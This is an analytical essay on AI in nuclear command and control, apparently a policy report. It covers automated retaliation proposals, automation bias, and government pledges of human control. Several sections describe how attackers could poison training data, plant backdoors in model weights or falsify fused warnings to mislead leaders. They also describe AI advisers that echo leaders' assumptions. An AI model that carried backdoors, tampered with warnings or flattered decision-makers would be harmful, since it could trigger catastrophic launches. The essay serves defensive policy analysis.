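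Podvig puts more weight on the people. He concludes that somebody still had to assess the situation before ordering a launch, though outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had. In a 1985 document that supports this, a senior Communist Party official, Oleg Belyakov, complained that his colleagues were neglecting a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system, which leaders would switch on in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". According to Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), the Soviet Union never built it. Belyakov is unlikely to have asked for such a system if the one tested in 1984 had already been fully automatic.

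On this evidence, Perimeter automated the delivery of a launch order and the firing of the missiles, but left the decision to people. American presidents dealt with the same fear by giving some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Blair (2014) writes that Soviet leaders, used to centralised control, found such delegation unacceptable and turned to automation instead.

### The case for an American counterpart

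In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need an automated system because its leaders had less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, and submarine-launched missiles about 15 minutes. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, and a stealthy cruise missile might escape detection for most of its flight. Such weapons might kill the president or wreck the command network before anyone could order retaliation.

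The two deterrence specialists considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as mobile land-based missiles, but it would have to accept enormous casualties before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent, an option they called antithetical to American values. Or it could put its own missiles close enough to its rivals to leave them equally short of time, and hope this led to arms control. They offered AI as a fourth option, admitted it was "no panacea", and said they mainly wanted the problem recognised.

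Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) described the system in more detail. A newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would analyse warning data and show the president which of those responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to the nearest scenario and itself authorise the response chosen for it. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy about it.

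Their strongest point is that a president today might have less than ten minutes to choose a response, and doesn't take part in the regular exercises that prepare everyone else. A choice made calmly in advance might well be better. But manual mode would also provide that benefit, and persuading presidents to join the exercises would provide some of it.

Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described their original proposal as giving AI control over the launch button, which is closer to what automatic mode would do. The president would already have decided how to answer an attack, but the system would decide whether there was one, which is the question Petrov faced in 1983.

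The argument from shrinking warning time also depends on what weapons a country has. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that missiles in fixed silos create much of the pressure to launch quickly, because an enemy can destroy them on the ground. A country without silo-based missiles would have less need to act on a warning. Hidden submarines ease that pressure too, although Lin warns that AI and better sensors could make them easier to find. Soviet planners were prepared to lose most of their mobile missile launchers. Podvig cites a document estimating that the roughly 15% that survived an attack could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

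The possible death of the leaders is therefore a better argument for automation than the possible loss of the weapons. But a state can prepare for its leaders' deaths by setting up reserve command posts and giving officers authority to act, as both superpowers did.

Lin writes that "no serious proposal" has emerged to let a computer make the launch decision. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode comes close, but few others have proposed anything similar. Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits (*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*).

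### Would people believe an automated threat?

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Strategists often compare such a confrontation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automating a launch could work the same way, since a computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless somebody programs it to.

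They tested this with British participants, using a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invading forces. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed that this automatic launch system is on.

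Each member of the public read one of these versions. The members of parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because there were so few of them.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
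| Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | Yes. Strong opposition was 20%, against 10.9% | No clear effect | Yes. Support was about nine points lower |
| Did it make accidental nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

Automation made the MPs more willing to back down, which is puzzling because they didn't think it made nuclear use any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The sample included only 117 MPs, so the result could change in a larger one.

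Making a nuclear threat explicit had a large effect too. An earlier version of the paper by Schwartz and Horowitz reports that after a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons, only 35% of the first public group expected Russia to use one if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. A leader could get much of the benefit by making an explicit threat, without building an automated launch system.

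The experiment suggests that automation could give a government more bargaining power, which would help that government but is a reason for everyone else to worry. In this scenario, the government that gains power is an aggressor trying to keep conquered territory. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz contrast this with the defensive purpose of Perimeter and of Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. They call automated launch "incredibly dangerous" and warn that states may be tempted by it anyway. Nobody has run a comparable test of whether a defensive system would discourage a surprise attack.

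### What hijacking does to the benefits

Automatic mode saves time by removing the minutes in which people might notice that something is wrong. During the 1979 false alarm, officers took about as long to reach a formal judgement as the hypersonic missile that Lowther and McGiffin describe would take to arrive. If an attacker had planted a false warning, a system fast enough to launch before that missile arrived would probably also launch before anyone could show that the warning was false.

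Lin thinks an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 test scenario for a real attack. That seems too strong, because the sensors' own data contradicted the warning. According to *Nuclear weapons AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), officers at the other command posts had separate displays for direct sensor data and for NORAD's analysis. A machine could compare the two as well if its designers kept them separate. But an attacker who controlled the comparison software could hide any disagreement.

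Lowther and McGiffin partly answer this by proposing that several algorithms of different designs assess the same data, and that a person step in if any of them disagree. This should stop many errors, though attacks that fool one model often fool others. But an attacker would only need to make one algorithm disagree to block automatic retaliation. The decision would then go back to a person who, by Lowther and McGiffin's own argument, might be dead or have no time to decide.

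How much hijacking reduces the assurance of retaliation depends on whether the automatic system backs up the human chain of command or replaces it. If it is only a backup, an attacker who disables it leaves the country roughly where it was before the system was built, provided the country hasn't neglected the human chain since. But an attacker who makes the system fire causes a disaster that couldn't have happened without it.

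An example with invented numbers shows how safe the system would need to be. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an enemy will launch a surprise attack on a country's leaders, and automatic retaliation would halve that chance. The system would then prevent one nuclear war every 2,000 years on average. If its own chance of launching wrongly, through hijacking or any other fault, were above 1 in 2,000 a year, it would start more wars than it prevented. The less likely a surprise attack is, the lower the system's chance of launching wrongly has to be.

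According to Podvig, Soviet designers wanted their command system to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Nobody could show that a system built on a learned model met that standard. Switching it on only in a crisis would reduce the time in which it could go wrong, but a backdoor could remain in the weights for years until then.

The gain in credibility is even harder to separate from the danger. An automated threat is believable because nobody can call it off, but that also means nobody could call off a launch ordered by an intruder. An override would let leaders stop a false launch, but an enemy might expect them to use it in a real attack too, which would make the threat less believable. An intruder might also take control of the override.

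An automated threat may remain somewhat credible even if humans can override the system. For their second public survey, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, partly because a real system might well have an override. Participants still found the automated threat more credible than the non-automated one. However, the new wording didn't tell them that an override existed, so it is unclear how credible they would have found the threat if they had known.

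Credibility also conflicts with secrecy. A threat can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more convincing by demonstrating or testing the system, but potential attackers would learn something about how it worked from each demonstration.

### Would fixed rules be safer?

A supporter of automation could accept all this and propose a system that doesn't learn. Like the fully automatic system that Belyakov wanted, it could follow a few written rules, such as launching only if sensors detect nuclear explosions and all contact with the leaders has stopped. It would have no training data or learned weights to attack, and engineers could check it more thoroughly than a learned model.

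This is a good reply to the threat of data poisoning, and requiring several conditions at once would also make a false launch harder to cause. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of faking each of three independent conditions. The chance of faking all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. But to prevent a genuine launch, the attacker needs to suppress only one. If each attempt also has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Adding conditions therefore helps to meet the "never" half of the always/never requirement but makes the "always" half harder to meet.

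The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the conditions are independent. If all three signals pass through the same computer, an intruder who controls it can fake them together. False data and tampering by insiders or suppliers would also remain threats. An automatic system must also hold whatever codes it needs to produce a valid launch order without human help. Anyone who took control of it might then be able to send an order that the forces would accept as genuine.

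Rules are also rigid. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate after a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have thought it was an accident. A program would allow for that only if its programmers had thought of it beforehand.

The safest rules would make the system wait for explosions, which are much harder to fake than a warning on a screen. But it then couldn't launch before the first missiles landed, so it would lose the speed that Lowther and McGiffin want. To launch earlier, it would have to judge from satellite and radar data whether an attack was coming. Lowther and McGiffin would give part of that job to algorithms and train future ones on data from existing sensors. The response could still follow fixed rules, but an attacker who poisoned the training data could influence when those rules applied.

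Lin's criteria for lower-risk uses of AI are a useful test even for a system that doesn't learn. They favour uses where mistakes have small consequences, people have time to review the output, evaluators have clear standards for judging it, and operators can isolate the system if it fails. Fixed rules would make such a system easier to evaluate. But a mistaken launch would be catastrophic, and the system's purpose would be to act when nobody was left to review its output.

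## Does keeping a human decision remove the danger?

A rule that only people may order a launch stops a hijacked system from firing weapons by itself, but the system can still mislead the person who decides. A president could follow the rule and still retaliate for an attack that never happened, or do nothing because the warning software dismissed a real one. The rule's value depends heavily on whether anyone between the sensors and the president can check the software's output against evidence the attacker hasn't tampered with.

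The false report about the Chinese ship in spring 2026 involved no known attacker, but it shows how far an AI error can spread through an organisation full of people. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the report circulated across the US military. Officials called off the operation after they determined that the analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) adds that military planes were already in the air by then, and that CNN's account doesn't explain how officials found the mistake. People did stop the operation, which counts in favour of human control. But a president facing incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes, far less than the days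 a ship can take to reach port.

### From sensor to decision

Suppose attackers have compromised the software that merges satellite and radar data, and it reports 40 incoming missiles when neither kind of sensor has detected any. An analyst who can see the separate readings would notice the contradiction at once. The officers who assess the attack get a summary listing "40 missiles, high confidence", though they can still telephone the sensor sites. Planners then assume the attack is real and prepare three responses with different targets. The president sees these three responses and how much time is left to choose.

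The false claim is the same at every step, but the people who receive it have less and less evidence against it.

| Step | What an attacker could falsify | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The signal | A sensor that works on a different physical principle |
| Summary | The account of what the sensors detected | The raw readings, if somebody looks at them |
| Options | Which responses appear and what they would supposedly achieve | Plans that staff worked out before the crisis |
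| Decision | Messages from outside the command chain, such as a forged statement by the enemy's leader | Direct contact with the other government |

Checks near the top of the table are the most useful, because they can stop false information before other people rely on it. Shanahan worries that errors from flawed models or tampering could spread through connected systems and give leaders false confidence in what they are told. He warns that there may be no time in a real crisis to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

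### How people treat machine advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. People make errors of commission when they act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. A human veto over launch can guard only against the first kind, because in the second there is no alarm to overrule.

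They also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. That would help an attacker with a backdoor, because after years of correct outputs, operators may believe they don't need to check.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an officer catches 90% of false warnings when examining the evidence, but examines it only one time in five after the AI system has been reliable for years. The officer then catches only 18% of false warnings (0.2 × 0.9) and approves the other 82%.

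Recent experiments suggest that military personnel are less gullible than this. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet tried to identify a target in a hypothetical scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. This let the researchers measure both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from an earlier nine-country survey. The cadets' trust in the algorithm more closely matched the algorithm's reliability than the public's did.

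The cadets' training, which includes courses on AI, may explain this, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. Only 236 of the 529 cadets they invited finished the survey. The public had answered by 2024, when people had less experience with AI. The 12-minute survey, which offered a tiny amount of course credit, also didn't put anyone under the pressure of a missile warning.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of an AI system that a military uses to choose targets. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the paper found strong evidence of algorithm aversion (reluctance to rely on an algorithm), especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

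The experiments don't settle how suspicious a leader would be of an AI in a nuclear crisis. A leader might be very suspicious of a machine that recommended a launch, because few decisions involve more collateral damage. But the Israeli participants were deciding whether to attack, while a warning system reports that somebody else is attacking, and people may question such a report less than a proposal to kill.

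The same researchers found that aversion fell when the system had features that explained its output. That helps when the system is right, but attackers who control the software that writes the explanations could use them to make a false output more convincing.

Reports from real wars are harder to interpret. Keating cites a report in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the targeting system Lavender, even though it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, the commanders knowingly accepted some errors, which is a different problem from trusting a machine too much.

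Keating also calls the ship incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. The public doesn't know what the analyst checked, so ordinary carelessness is an equally possible explanation. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who co-wrote the study of the 580-player wargame, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

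### When people distrust the machine

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology ran for a US State Department project, in which players tended to distrust the AI. They acted as national security advisers during a crisis between four fictional countries. AI's role grew during the game, from basic tools to merging several streams of data, then using the merged data to support decisions, and finally helping with targeting. One round included attacks on the decision support.

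The players trusted human sources more than machine ones. Some thought that leaders have learned how much to doubt a human source but not how much to doubt an algorithm. Others suspected that people overestimate the accuracy of intelligence from human sources. Fear of data poisoning was strongest when policymakers had to rely on a single system that merged all the data.

These findings are impressions from a discussion, and Wehsener and colleagues leave it to later research to measure the gap in confidence. The players included AI researchers, who knew which technical questions to ask. The organisers think decision-makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results. They also suggest that distrust may fade as people get used to AI, so a leader in 2035 might not react as these players did.

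Distrusting a warning helps if it is false but is dangerous if it is true. The players recognised that leaders who doubted a system might mistrust it when it was correct and trust it when it was wrong. Wehsener and colleagues call the attacker's gain from this confusion the "liar's dividend". The confusion could paralyse decision-making or cause accidental escalation. An attacker might benefit even if the victim discovered the poisoning, because the victim would then wonder what else was false.

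Some players wanted to respond to a suspected breach by going back to the last data they trusted, but weren't sure this was technically possible. Engineers could restore an older copy of a model fairly quickly. That would help only if they had saved the copy before the poisoning, and during a crisis they might not know when the poisoning happened.

Distrusting a machine does not always make people more cautious either. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. In a nuclear crisis, officers who expected an attack might similarly dismiss software that correctly identified an alarm as false.

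A state with missile submarines hidden at sea is safer doubting a warning too much than too little. If it doubts a true warning, it could lose its bombers and land-based missiles but still retaliate with its submarines, whereas believing a false one could start a nuclear war. It is less clear that doubt is safer for a state that expects a first strike to destroy most of its weapons or kill everyone with the authority to use them.

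### A limit on the risk itself

Governments have mostly responded to these problems by promising to keep humans in control. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, object that such a promise prescribes a method without specifying how safe the result must be. They prefer to specify the result and leave the method open, as American regulators of civilian nuclear power do. Those regulators illustrate the approach with skydiving, where a rule can require that a parachute open above 5,000 feet and let the manufacturer choose between a rip-cord and an automatic device.

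Saltini and Pan propose that nuclear powers agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear use, then turn this into a number, such as a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. Each state could design its own system but would have to work out whether it met the limit. One tool for this is an event tree, which starts with a fault and traces each way the safeguards could catch or miss it. The chance of disaster along one path is the chance of the fault multiplied by the chance that each safeguard fails in turn.

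In their example, a model "hallucinates" threat data, generating false information without any attacker being involved. Backup systems may correct the data, or operators may check it against the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, the false data influences recommendations for a strike. The table below adds invented numbers to this example, and its second column covers the case where an attacker has designed the false data to get past the checks.

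| | Accidental error | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| False threat data enters the system | 1 in 10 each year | 1 in 10 each year |
| Backup systems miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Operators miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Leader orders a launch because of it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Risk of a mistaken launch | 1 in 10 million each year | 1 in 4,000 each year |

With the same safeguards, the attack is 2,500 times as likely to get through in the second column as in the first. Testing can supply figures only for the first column, and those in the second would remain largely guesswork. A state could therefore calculate that it meets the limit when it is actually far from meeting it.

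Saltini and Pan acknowledge some of the difficulty. They accept that event trees don't handle human and organisational failings well, and that governments may find they can't calculate the risk with any confidence. They argue that the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show how inadequate the promises of human control were. Without a numerical limit, they write, those promises provide "little more than an illusion of safety".

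This criticism undervalues the human decision, which is the only safeguard in the table's second column that still works well. Without it, the risk would be 1 in 40 a year. The criticism applies better to governments that treat the human decision as sufficient and don't examine the information that reaches the person making it.

### Misjudgement without an attacker

People can misuse accurate information too. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could trigger a nuclear war through its effects on human psychology. It could amplify blind spots in people's thinking, speed up escalation, and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis.

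*What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (Yarhi-Milo, 2026) describes one way the first of these could happen. AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the apparent authority of objective analysis. Suppose a president already suspects that a rival's military exercise is cover for an attack, and asks an AI system for evidence. The system finds ten suspicious details, all of them true, but does not mention that last year's exercise had the same ten, which a human adviser might have pointed out.

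If Slovic and Lin are right, securing a model against tampering would not make it a safe adviser. Their account also suggests that hijacking would be easier, because an attacker could exploit the same weaknesses with a fairly small distortion. The attacker could make the model slightly favour evidence of hostile intent, without making it report a missile that didn't exist. Its output would look much like a hawkish analyst's, and anyone checking a single report would find no falsehood in it.

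The AI Frontiers essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also sees people as the main danger, but it rejects the idea that AI will start a nuclear war any time soon. None of this work offers a way to measure how much AI adds to mistakes that leaders would have made anyway.

### Separate sources and separate software

Requiring warning from two kinds of sensor, the oldest remedy, works against a hijacked model only if a person can still see the two readings separately. Waiting for the second sensor also takes time, and some weapons may never give a clear signal to both sensors.

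Using different software from different suppliers would also help, though attacks often work on more than one model. Even without an attacker, the models may share a gap in their training. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Two models trained mostly on peacetime data could agree in a crisis and both be wrong.

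A system that checks its own work provides much less protection. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, as Agahi recounts. Keating says outdated data probably caused the strike, and that questions remain about the role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI command-and-control system. Its maker, Palantir, has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. This could catch an outdated record, but it would do little against an attacker who controlled the program doing the review.

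How officers use a model also matters. Technical experts in the 2023 exercise preferred using an algorithm to suggest ideas for people to verify, and were warier of using it to do the verifying. For missile warning, this would favour software that flags possible attacks over software that removes supposed false alarms, because people may never look at the alarms it removes. Staff would have more work, however, because they would have to examine every alarm that the software could have dismissed. Agahi sees value in using AI for verification, for example to compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, but notes that judging whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that a model may lack.

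### More time to decide

Most of these checks need time. In principle, AI could free up that time by doing the routine work and leaving people to make the important choices. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this hope. If software prepared a president's options in two minutes instead of ten, the staff could spend the other eight looking for signs of tampering.

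In practice, militaries have tended to use the time AI saves to strike faster. In the war with Iran, the United States used the Maven system to attack thousands of targets in a short period. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had over 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That left far fewer people who might have noticed that something was wrong.

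A state can gain time more reliably by depending on weapons that would survive an attack, because its leaders can then wait for radar confirmation or even for the first explosions. Waiting protects against false alarms caused by hijacked software, faulty chips or sunlight on clouds but, as Lowther and McGiffin pointed out, it means accepting enormous casualties before responding.

### Keeping AI out of some functions

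Shanahan suggests that careful study might show that some combinations of AI uses are so dangerous that states should ban them. In the meantime, he wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, in assessments that support nuclear options. With such a label, a president's advisers would know which claims to check first, but not whether anyone had tampered with the model. The label could also be dropped when one report quotes another, or never appear if the AI was in a conventional system several steps removed from the assessment.

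Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks options for commanders. They blame this gap on a flawed assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact.

A narrower prohibition would be easier to enforce. A state could keep learned models out of at least one channel between the sensors and the officers who assess an attack, so that the officers could always compare the AI's output with readings it hadn't processed. This would help only if the officers used those readings. In June 1980, NORAD told Strategic Air Command's duty controller that there was no sign of a launch, but the controller still sent the bomber crews to start their engines.

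## What have governments promised, and do they cite hacking as a reason?

The United States, Britain, France, China and India have all said that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. None of them gave hacking as a reason. Among the main official texts, only a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 mentions intrusion into AI systems, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

### A sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review

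The American promise began as a proposal from Chris McGuire, who was then working at the White House. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a recorded conversation with two former US officials, he recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. A national commission on AI had recommended similar restrictions earlier that year. Defense Department staff found the idea odd, he says, because they couldn't see why anyone would want to automate such a decision. He thinks the proposal got through partly because they had more pressing things to argue about.

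In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who later ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, says the sentence came in a paragraph about unintended escalation, such as the accidental use of a weapon. The review also discusses cyber threats to nuclear command, but in a separate passage about modernisation. Its drafters evidently considered both AI and hacking but didn't connect them.

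Britain and France made similar promises the same year. They and the United States issued a joint version in a paper on "responsible practices" for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits them to negotiate disarmament. The three governments promised "human control and involvement" instead of the American review's "a human in the loop", but covered the same actions. They presented this as long-standing policy and as part of responsible behaviour. France repeated the wording at the UN on behalf of all three in October 2025, so the promise survived the change of administration in Washington.

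The word "informing" extends this promise to work done before the decision, such as analysing a warning or drafting options. The promise therefore covers levels 3 and 4 of AI involvement as well as level 5. But it only requires people to be involved in that work, not to check whether anyone has altered the software they rely on.

The promise may also cover less than it seems once a war has started. Vaddi imagines a president approving a single strike option, and autonomous weapons already in the region carrying it out without separate approval for each target. No American nuclear delivery system has that kind of autonomy now. McGuire expects that after the first nuclear use, AI would probably make many decisions, possibly including further nuclear strikes. Both are firm about human control only for the initial decision, although the 2022 wording covers every action critical to carrying out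 the president's decisions. They were speaking for themselves, but if former officials who worked on the policy read it this loosely, a rival might too.

### One sentence from Biden and Xi

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had worked for about two years to get China to make such a statement. McGuire notes that China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy.

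Their sentence is narrower than the American, British and French one because it leaves out "informing and executing". Both governments would still be keeping their promise if an AI system detected an attack, judged it to be real and ranked the possible responses, as long as a person made the final choice.

Vaddi wouldn't call the statement an agreement. Each government published the same sentence in its own account of the meeting, but neither signed anything or accepted any inspection. The two leaders also spoke of developing military AI prudently and responsibly, but did not mention attackers. Guerra (2024) reports in *Modernizing Arms Control* that progress then stalled because Beijing set preconditions for further talks, including American concessions on Taiwan.

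### The General Assembly resolution

Mexico led the effort to bring the subject to the UN. It submitted a draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta (United Nations, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The General Assembly adopted the final text on 1 December 2025.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are abolished. It urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also asks those states to tell other governments how they put the policies into practice, though only voluntarily and as far as national security allows.

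Despite the word "demands", the General Assembly can only make recommendations to states on such matters. Mexico assured other delegations that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new mechanism. The resolution's main practical effect was to put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the session that began in September 2026. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, considers that useful in itself because it gives governments a regular place to discuss human oversight of these systems.

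The preamble says AI could distort the information decision-makers see and leave them less time to act, and that biases could affect its training data and design. It also lists "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" among AI's inherent technical limitations, and warns that these could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use.

This is the clearest official recognition of the hijacking problem, but it is only two words in a long sentence about errors. The resolution mentions training data only in connection with bias, so deliberate data poisoning would have to count as "exploitation". It doesn't ask states to check their models for tampering or to record where their data came from.

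Some supporters were more direct. Zimbabwe's delegate said nuclear weapons needed protection from both malicious and mistaken AI-related commands, and called for "total and uncompromised human control", according to an automatically generated record of the meeting (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that many experts, including former military officials, had warned that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making systems and lead to a hasty launch.

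### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations meeting record names the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. A month earlier, the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had voted 115 to 8 in favor, also with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

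Three of the states that voted against the resolution, France, Britain and the United States, had already promised much of what it asks for. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered jointly with the other two, gives one objection, that the text didn't sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and then repeats the three governments' commitment to human control. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) adds no further reason and refers readers to the joint statement. The better-known US complaint, that the UN was moving towards "centralized control over a critical technology", concerned a separate and broader resolution on military AI.

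Egypt's delegate expressed frustration that Mexico had weakened the draft considerably to seek agreement and the nuclear-weapon states still would not support it.

Russia gave a fuller explanation, recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), another automatically generated record. It argued that governments should discuss AI in nuclear command as part of overall strategic stability, and mainly among states that have nuclear weapons. It also called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. Russia said that without shared definitions, any commitment would be speculative and open to different readings.

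This point has some merit. A system that launches unless an officer cancels within two minutes has a human on the loop, and one government might call that human control while another would not. But Russia could have proposed a definition or described its own policy, and its statement did neither. Russia remains the largest nuclear power without a public promise comparable to the American one, and it inherited Perimeter.

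India said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. It abstained because it thought the concepts needed more discussion, AI might improve nuclear command, and the UN shouldn't stigmatise a whole technology. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on American protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia, in a similar position, wanted the same but voted in favour, partly to show that other countries expected openness about nuclear policy.

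North Korea, by contrast, adopted a law in September 2022 that provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch the weapons.

### A Swiss objection to the word "intrusion"

None of these states argued that their systems were safe from hacking. Switzerland came closest to debating the subject. It voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained in a separate vote on the paragraph that mentions malfunction, exploitation and intrusion.

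The Swiss delegate said that the paragraph seemed to confuse general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI, and that it might exaggerate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

The first criticism is partly right, since intruders can break into ordinary software too. The paragraph would have been better if it had named the weaknesses that only AI has, such as data poisoning and altered weights. That would have answered the Swiss objection and shown governments what to look for.

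The second criticism is fair for maintenance or warning software, where people can catch an error before it leads to a launch. It doesn't hold for a system with launch authority, which the resolution is meant to prevent.

The broader resolution on military AI led to an informal exchange in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first meeting held under the UN on what military AI means for international security. It was a consultation rather than a negotiation, so it could not produce binding rules.

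### What American law requires

In December 2024 Congress declared it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The declaration is in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that governs military programmes. It mentions the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from those in command, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

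This comes closer to security language than any of the international promises, since an attacker would try to undermine integrity and validated messages. But Congress was concerned that AI could weaken the safeguards, and did not mention attackers corrupting the AI. A statement of policy also has little force. It forbids no spending and sets no penalty, so the Pentagon could interpret it loosely without clearly breaking the law.

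Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed a firmer rule, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act. It would bar the government from spending money on an autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or choose targets for one, without meaningful human control. Congress controls the military's budget, so a spending ban would constrain the military. The ban would do little about hijacked decision support, because a launch ordered by a misled president would still comply.

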